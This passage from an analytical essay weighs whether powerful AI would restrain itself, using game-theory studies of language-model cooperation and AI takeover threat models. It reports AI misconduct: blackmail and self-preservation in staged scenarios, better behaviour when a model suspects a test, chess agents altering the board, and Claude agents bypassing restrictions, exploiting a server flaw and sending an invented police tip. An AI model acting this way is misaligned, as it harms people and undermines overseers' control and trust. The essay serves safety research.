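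Risk makes rules even harder to write. Almost every action an AI takes has some tiny chance of leading to a forbidden result, so a rule against taking *any* chance would stop it from doing almost anything. A limit of 1 per cent on each action would be less restrictive, but an agent could split a dangerous project into ten steps with a 0.9 per cent risk each, for a total risk of nearly 9 per cent. A limit on the whole project would prevent this, unless the agent could also decide where one project ended and the next began.

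People who keep a promise usually care about its purpose, so they don't look for ways around it. Someone who cares why she shouldn't rob a bakery wouldn't send her cousin to do it, even if the rule only forbade her from robbing it herself. Rules may likewise restrain a superintelligence better if it cares about their purpose than if it treats them as obstacles.

### Machines unsure of what people want

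Russell's remedy for the coffee robot, leaving it unsure what people want, might also produce restraint. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) analyzes when such a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot has a plan that may or may not be good for a particular human. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

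Suppose the plan will be worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being good. Going ahead is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Switching itself off is worth 0 to the robot. If the human always recognises a bad plan, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will allow good plans and stop bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

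Real people make mistakes, and the robot may become surer of itself as it learns.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Go ahead | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the probability that the human is right exceeds the robot's confidence in its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. A superintelligence might decide that adults can't be trusted with an off switch either, and it might be correct.

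So the robot's doubt restrains it most while it is still learning, which is when people most need to correct it. This is an advantage over a robot with a fixed goal, but it doesn't protect people from a robot that is confident and mistaken. Doubt also wouldn't restrain an AI that was merely unsure how many paperclips to make, since it would gain nothing by asking people unless it thought they knew the right number.

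### Whether slight concern would be enough

Perhaps a superintelligence would not need to care about people very much, since a superintelligence with the whole solar system at its disposal could spare them at little cost. Imagine that it surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. To let Earth have its usual daylight, it would have to leave a gap. Earth shows the Sun a disc of radius *R*, and at Earth's distance *d* the Sun's light is spread over a whole sphere, so the share that Earth receives is

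π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.37 million m)² / (4 × (149.6 billion m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. A permanent opening all the way round would take about one part in 23,000.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who then had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. That is the same share of his wealth, but he would still refuse, because the sum being small gives him no reason to hand it over. This fully answers the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to make people safe.

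Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the training of AI with human feedback, makes a different argument, that the AI might want to spare people a little. In an online exchange with Soares, he observed that humans care somewhat about what weaker creatures want, even powerless ones. People don't kill cows for no reason, and he is confident that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting weak creatures it came across. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, and an AI with many mixed desires, trained to imitate and please people, might easily pick up a trace of the same concern. The comparison with Arnault doesn't refute this argument, because he does buy things he wants.

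Small differences in that trace matter a great deal.

| Share of the Sun's output given to people | Compared with the sunlight Earth now gets |
|---|---|
| One millionth | About 2,200 times as much |
| One billionth | About twice as much |
| One trillionth | About 1/450 |

A trillionth of the Sun's output would leave Earth dark and frozen, but it would still be roughly twenty times the energy humanity now uses, enough to keep everyone alive in heated shelters. Christiano said he didn't think people would have to die at a billionth.

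Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI's slight concern for humans would probably be directed at the wrong thing. An AI could grant every human wish, including someone's wish for the end of the world. It could hold people forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, which vastly outnumber us. They also doubt that a small concern would stay separate from the AI's other desires. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly alter them to suit its other desires.

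Christiano answered that anyone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else, and people could clearly tell an AI that they didn't want to die. This argument is persuasive if the AI cares even slightly about what people want, because it can understand that objection without solving all of moral philosophy. The argument is much weaker if the AI cares about something that merely resembles people, such as lively conversation, which it could get with fewer resources without them. During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with the wrong goals would keep people and reshape them to its taste instead of killing them.

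The sunlight calculation also assumes that the AI already has the whole solar system. At first it would have only Earth, and leaving Earth alone would mean giving up nearly everything within reach. Christiano himself estimates that an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people, partly through conflict and breakneck industrialisation. According to *But why would the AI kill us*, survivors would pose a risk as well as use up resources, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. A mature superintelligence could presumably guard against that with little effort, but a new one might not take the chance.

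Neither side of this dispute addresses whether people would be free. If the AI let them live on a billionth of the Sun's light, they would be as much at its mercy as slaves are at the mercy of a kind master.

### Gentleness and boundaries

Caring about others can mean leaving them alone. *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) starts from a documentary about Craig Foster, a diver who befriended a wild octopus. Foster held out his hand and kept still until she reached out an arm and touched it. His gentleness was restraint, because he was much stronger and could easily have caught her. Carlsmith compares him with Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears and loved them, until one killed and ate him. Treadwell's gentleness was closer to trust, because the bears were much stronger than he was.

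In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that a paperclip maximiser is frightening partly because it disregards boundaries. It takes other people's land, belongings and bodies without asking. Neighbours with different religions often want very different things but still stay out of each other's houses. An AI with strange goals could respect boundaries in the same way.

Restraint avoids much of what worries Yudkowsky and Soares about an AI that cares only slightly about people. An agent that tries to fulfil people's wishes may interpret them horribly, while one that stays out of people's lives has less to interpret. It still has to know where the boundaries are, though, and people have never had to settle that for a being of this kind. For example, nobody owns the sunlight on its way to Earth, so an AI could respect every property right in the world and still block that light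 with solar collectors in space.

Carlsmith also applies the point to people, who are the stronger side for now. According to *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series*, he worries that people who expect a world of conflict make one slightly more likely. But Treadwell's case is a warning against assuming that good treatment is enough.

### One exception among many

The discussion so far has considered only one powerful agent. If there are many, most may hold back and one may not. Yudkowsky points out that some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but this has never stopped others from becoming billionaires. He thinks AI companies would even seek out an AI that doesn't hold back. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

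Restraint can also be a handicap, as it was for Hendrycks's law-abiding agents. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models families of AI systems that compete for computers and money. Some use part of their resources to serve people, while self-directed ones use everything to make more of themselves. The self-directed families would win on this difference alone, but people can repair the helpful systems after a failure or give them extra resources. A family that uses a tenth of its resources to serve people can keep up as long as people's help is worth at least that tenth, which requires people to still have something valuable to give.

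The restrained agents may also stop the exception themselves, if they act quickly enough. Suppose their combined strength is 90, and an expanding AI starts at 10 and doubles every month. They can still defeat it after three months, when it reaches 80, but not after four, when it reaches 160. If they take two months to notice it and one to agree on a response, they succeed, but if agreeing takes a month longer, they fail. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of danger "a cosmic paradox of tolerance", because a mind that tolerates no others could use an early lead to shut out all the rest.

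A large group of peaceful AIs offers less protection than it seems to if its members are alike. Systems from the same family may share a trained model and computers, so a single flaw could disable them all or make them all lose their restraint at once. Superior strength also helps little where attack is much easier than defence. Ninety peaceful AIs might not be able to protect people from one that released an engineered virus.

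Restrained agents that are strong and quick enough to stop an agent that tries to dominate must also be willing to do so, which depends on why they hold back. One that wants only ten paperclips may not care who rules the world as long as its workshop is safe. One with a strict rule against using force may let the aggressor win, and one that defers to people may lose a month waiting for them to decide. Agents that respect boundaries and object when others cross them have the best reason to step in. They would then need to disarm the aggressor without keeping its power, because an alliance that can stop anyone has unchecked power over everyone unless its members would stop one another.

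## How present AI systems behave as they grow more capable

Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, but researchers can compare language models that differ in ability. In the studies so far, models do not become steadily more cooperative or more domineering as they improve. We might expect them to if intelligence by itself made agents behave either way. How often a model cooperates depends less on its ability than on which company trained it, how researchers word the task and how its partner behaves.

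### Reasoning and "calculated greed"

Much of this research compares ordinary models, which answer at once, with reasoning models, which first write out their working at length. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game. Four players have 100 points each, which they either keep or put into a common fund. The fund then doubles and goes to all four in equal shares. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points she contributes, so she does better by keeping them and still taking her share of what the others give.

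OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while its reasoning model o1 contributed in only 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, and its reasoning version contributed twice. The standard model from the Chinese company DeepSeek contributed 23 times, and its reasoning model never did. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, contributing 99 times when it answered at once and 93 times when it reasoned first. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the decision in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell to 33 per cent. In one five-step trial, its last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

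In a single round, a player earns the most by keeping the points, so a model that reaches that answer has reasoned correctly about the game, although the instructions never told it to earn as much as possible. The ten-round version is better evidence that something went wrong, because groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less, and the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. The high-scoring students in Proto and colleagues' experiments learned within a few matches that they earned more by cooperating, whereas all-o1 groups kept contributing only about 20 per cent of the time.

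In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from a longer game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a fund that grew by 60 per cent before its members shared it equally. The copies could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in the experiment that inspired this one. Copies of o1-mini contributed 5.4, and one explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

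The same study gives a reason to doubt that reasoning makes models greedy. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when set to reason longer, giving 9.3 tokens on the low setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, though the researchers could afford only one run on high. But its groups earned less as they contributed more, apparently because their members punished each other more. On the high setting they averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

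Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which several models drew on a shared resource. Smaller models used it up despite aiming to conserve it. Capability probably helped there because a model also has to work out how much it can safely take.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, an older paper by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), found that GPT-4 was a capable but unforgiving partner. It cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma until the other player defected once, and then defected for the rest of the game. It did worse in the battle of the sexes, where it kept choosing the outcome it preferred instead of taking turns. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before making its own.

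### Whether newer models are less cooperative

The sharp drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado saw in o1 has not continued in the leading models. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had two generations of models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. A player got 5 points if both cooperated, 3 if both defected, 7 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector. Among the older models, GPT-4o cooperated least, at 43 per cent, and Claude 3.5 most, at 57 per cent. The newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all reason before answering and cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time.

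These averages don't show how much the newer models adapted to their partners, which were programs with fixed strategies. They cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent of the time with an exploitative one. They also understood the rules better. In a variant where cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, the older models still defected about 40 per cent of the time, and the newer ones never did. Some of the apparent selfishness of weaker models may therefore be confusion about the rules.

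Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about equally good at auctions, guessing games and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest recent model in the study, to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it would cooperate than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned first.

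Cooperation moved in opposite directions over time at different companies. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent to 28 and then 57. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the difference. Size within a generation may matter more. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its cheapest ones.

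The exact differences in cooperation rates between models are less reliable, because nine leading models played only against fixed programs, once per pairing, while the others also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected, so its average would have been quite different with other partners. Its partners' behaviour doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's low average, because it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after they had cooperated.

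Models from different companies or years differ in training as well as in how much they reason, so varying the amount of reasoning within one model is more informative. The o3-mini figures below are the share of its tokens that it contributed, and the other figures are the share of decisions in which the model cooperated.

| Model and game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one round of public goods | 96% | 33% |
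| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one round of public goods | 99% | 93% |
| o3-mini, repeated public goods | 46% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated games | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, repeated games | 39–40% | 39–40% |

Reasoning sharply lowered cooperation only in GPT-4o playing a single-round game, where cooperating doesn't benefit the player. In the repeated games, where cooperating can benefit the player, reasoning made little difference or was associated with more cooperation. This fits the view that reasoning helps a model work out how to achieve a given aim, while training has more influence on whether that aim includes benefiting other players.

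### Wording, memory and partners

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but in Affonso's games its cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5 per cent, even in the first round. Li and Shirado described cooperating as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labelled the options with random letters and listed the payoffs. The studies differed in other ways too, but a tendency to cooperate that can change this much with the set-up is hardly a fixed trait of the model.

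Small additions to the instructions can also change a model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which Lorè and Heydari told a model playing a game that it was dealing with, for example, a diplomatic counterpart or a casual friend. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to these descriptions, while GPT-4 showed more grasp of the game's underlying structure. Affonso also cites a study in which AI agents complied with requests to act dishonestly 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for human agents. A person who wants to exploit others could therefore find an AI very useful, even if the AI has no such wish.

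The amount of history a model is given also changes its behaviour, sometimes erratically. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports results for Llama-4-Scout, another Meta model, in several games played without explicit reasoning. In one of them, it always cooperated when shown no earlier rounds, almost never when shown one or two, 99 per cent of the time when shown three, and never when shown five. When shown 80 rounds, it cooperated 67 per cent of the time on average, but the results varied so much that two of the three runs probably ended in nearly full cooperation and the third in almost none. These results are not good evidence of either a kind or a domineering character. The paper's main finding is that a longer memory tends to erode cooperation, and *Coopshift* (2026) reports that the later stages of training amplify this effect.

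Models may also cooperate with some partners and not others. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers gave each of nine models a score for how similar its partner was to it. Models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly to full cooperation once the score was high enough, Gemini and Grok changed more gradually, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random. A player who expects a near-copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate. But people are not near-copies of a language model, so if AI systems cooperate mostly with systems like themselves, a high cooperation rate among them should do little to reassure people. Affonso mentions a milder case of the same problem, in which pricing programs learned without instruction to keep prices high together, at their customers' expense.

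Models that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma do not make especially modest demands when they bargain. The models that played each other in Affonso's negotiation games demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of what was on offer, whether or not they cooperated much in the dilemma.

All these games share a weakness as tests, because language models have been trained on decades of game theorists' writing about them. When de Melo and colleagues asked the newer models to explain their moves, some of the explanations mentioned tit-for-tat, the textbook strategy of copying the partner's last move. A model may have learned how a sensible player acts in a famous game without being disposed to act that way when it runs a company's purchasing department.

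### Tests of instrumental goals

Games of this kind give a model no way to gain power over its partner, so researchers also place models in settings where they could take resources or resist control. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading models run a computer system inside a sealed test environment. They checked whether the models acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown beyond what the task required. After correcting for errors by the AI that judged the models' behaviour, they estimated that models did so in 0 to about 5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they explicitly told models to seek power, their method detected this every time.

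This is evidence that present models seldom seek power for no reason, as one would expect if they lack a dominance drive. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because ordinary system administration gives an agent little use for extra power, and the definition excludes any amount of power that the task requires. Azarm and Wei also found two more pronounced problems. One was specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of an instruction but misses its purpose. The other was resistance to people changing its goals, which is closer to what Bostrom predicted.

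*Institutional AI* (2026) reports that a systematic review found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in existing systems, and suggested that this was probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but if the absence of power-seeking shows only that models are still too weak, then tests on today's models can support the theory that greater intelligence leads to power-seeking but can't count against it.

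Models do sometimes break rules to win. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language, describes agents playing chess against Stockfish, a far stronger program. Some occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when researchers had told them they couldn't win by normal play. The chess computers that Boudry found easy to control could only move pieces, but a language model that can also edit files has other ways to win.

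Rule-breaking could be the consistent pursuit of a goal or just erratic behaviour, and the difference matters because an erratic agent would make a poor conqueror. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times. An archer whose arrows all land to the left of the target has a consistent error, or bias, while one whose arrows land all over the place has a random error, or variance. The researchers measure incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance:

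incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 16, for example, has an incoherence of 16/(3² + 16), or 64 per cent. Whether larger models were more or less coherent in their errors depended on the experiment. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents, and think it less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their mixed results support only part of that forecast, because a model that makes random mistakes on hard tasks could still be quite consistent about which limits it ignores.

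The most alarming results come from Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which some models blackmailed people in up to 96 per cent of runs of invented workplace scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. If so, the models picked up something like a villain's motives from human writing, which complicates LeCun and Pinker's argument. It also suggests a remedy, since developers can change what a model learns. According to The Jerusalem Post, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these tests.

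A perfect score means less if the model knows it is being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic declining to report full results from one such set of scenarios for Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect record. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust them to show what it would do in a real emergency. Upstox, an Indian financial site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test, although Anthropic didn't think this had hidden any important problem. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" because they have to establish whether a model *will* misbehave, not merely whether it can. In more recent case studies, Anthropic has also described models that disobeyed a user in order to protect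 another model or influence an evaluation.

### Overstepping a limit to finish a task

Records of what models do in ordinary use and in less staged tests avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it got data that required a fee or an access token. It also submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that this was a police department's online form and that the tip Claude sent was invented.

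Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact, and considers them much less serious than four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic found two recurring faults in those incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was reckless, meaning it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

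Recklessness of this kind looks much more like Russell's coffee robot than Pinker's alpha male. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have reason to keep access to a database after finding the figure it needed, or to seize systems unrelated to its task. Anthropic describes no such behavior in these incidents. Claude seems to have treated the fee and the access token as obstacles to finishing its task.

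Instrumental reasoning is only one possible explanation. Training that rewards finished tasks could give a model a habit of pushing past obstacles, whether or not it considers what it would gain each time. A model may also overstep a limit without realising it because it has misread its situation. One test to distinguish these explanations would be to offer a model a forbidden option that doesn't help with its task. An agent that reasons about means should ignore the option, while an agent with a strong enough habit might take it anyway. An agent with a dominance drive should take it if it leads to control over somebody.

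None of these explanations makes the behaviour harmless. For Pettit, restrictions are among the checks that keep people free from domination. If an agent bypasses restrictions whenever they obstruct its task, people have to rely on it never having a task that requires something worse. Still, dodging a database fee is very far from ruling people, and Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity applies here.

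It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Rijo notes that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. For the more serious kind, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no cases as bad as the four already known. The first stage of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only about 2 per cent of the transcripts, so the result doesn't establish a rate of four in 481 million. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access on and its usual safeguards off.

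These reports also don't establish whether more capable models overstep more often. If they do, it might be because they are better at finding ways round restrictions, not because they want anything different. Suppose two models each have a reason to get round a restriction in one in ten of their tasks, and do so whenever they find a way. If the weaker model finds a way one time in a hundred, it oversteps in 0.1 per cent of its tasks. If the stronger model finds one a fifth of the time, it oversteps in 2 per cent, twenty times as often. Training that made the stronger model less willing to overstep could hide this effect. Developers usually improve a model's abilities and its behaviour together, so comparing two released models can't separate the effects of each.

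### Partners who can't retaliate

No present model has had overwhelming power over people. The agents in these incidents worked for companies that could stop them, retrain them or cut off their internet access. Anthropic afterwards cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. Good behaviour under those conditions might be restraint, but it might also come from expecting misbehaviour to be caught.

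Li and Shirado also used the dictator game, the closest these experiments come to overwhelming power. The model has 100 points, its partner has none, and the model decides how many to hand over. Like Hume's weak creatures, the partner can do nothing about the decision. GPT-4o gave away half its points on average and o1 gave 42. In the other three families, the ordinary models gave between 41 and 49, and the reasoning versions between 28 and 32. Reasoning made every family less generous, but even the least generous model gave away more than a quarter of its points when it could have kept them all without penalty.

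A player who defects in the last round of a repeated game faces no retaliation. In de Melo and colleagues' game, defecting against a generous partner in that round earned 7 points instead of 5. Claude 4.6 always cooperated anyway, while GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had described its partner as cooperative; otherwise, its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expressions. The three models had cooperated at almost the same rate over the whole game, so their overall rates didn't show how differently they would behave in the last round.

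In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have applied the reasoning that makes defection attractive at the end. Defecting would also have gained it only 2 points, which it could not spend on anything. A model that turns down 2 points might not turn down control of a power grid, and researchers cannot safely test this by offering it real control.
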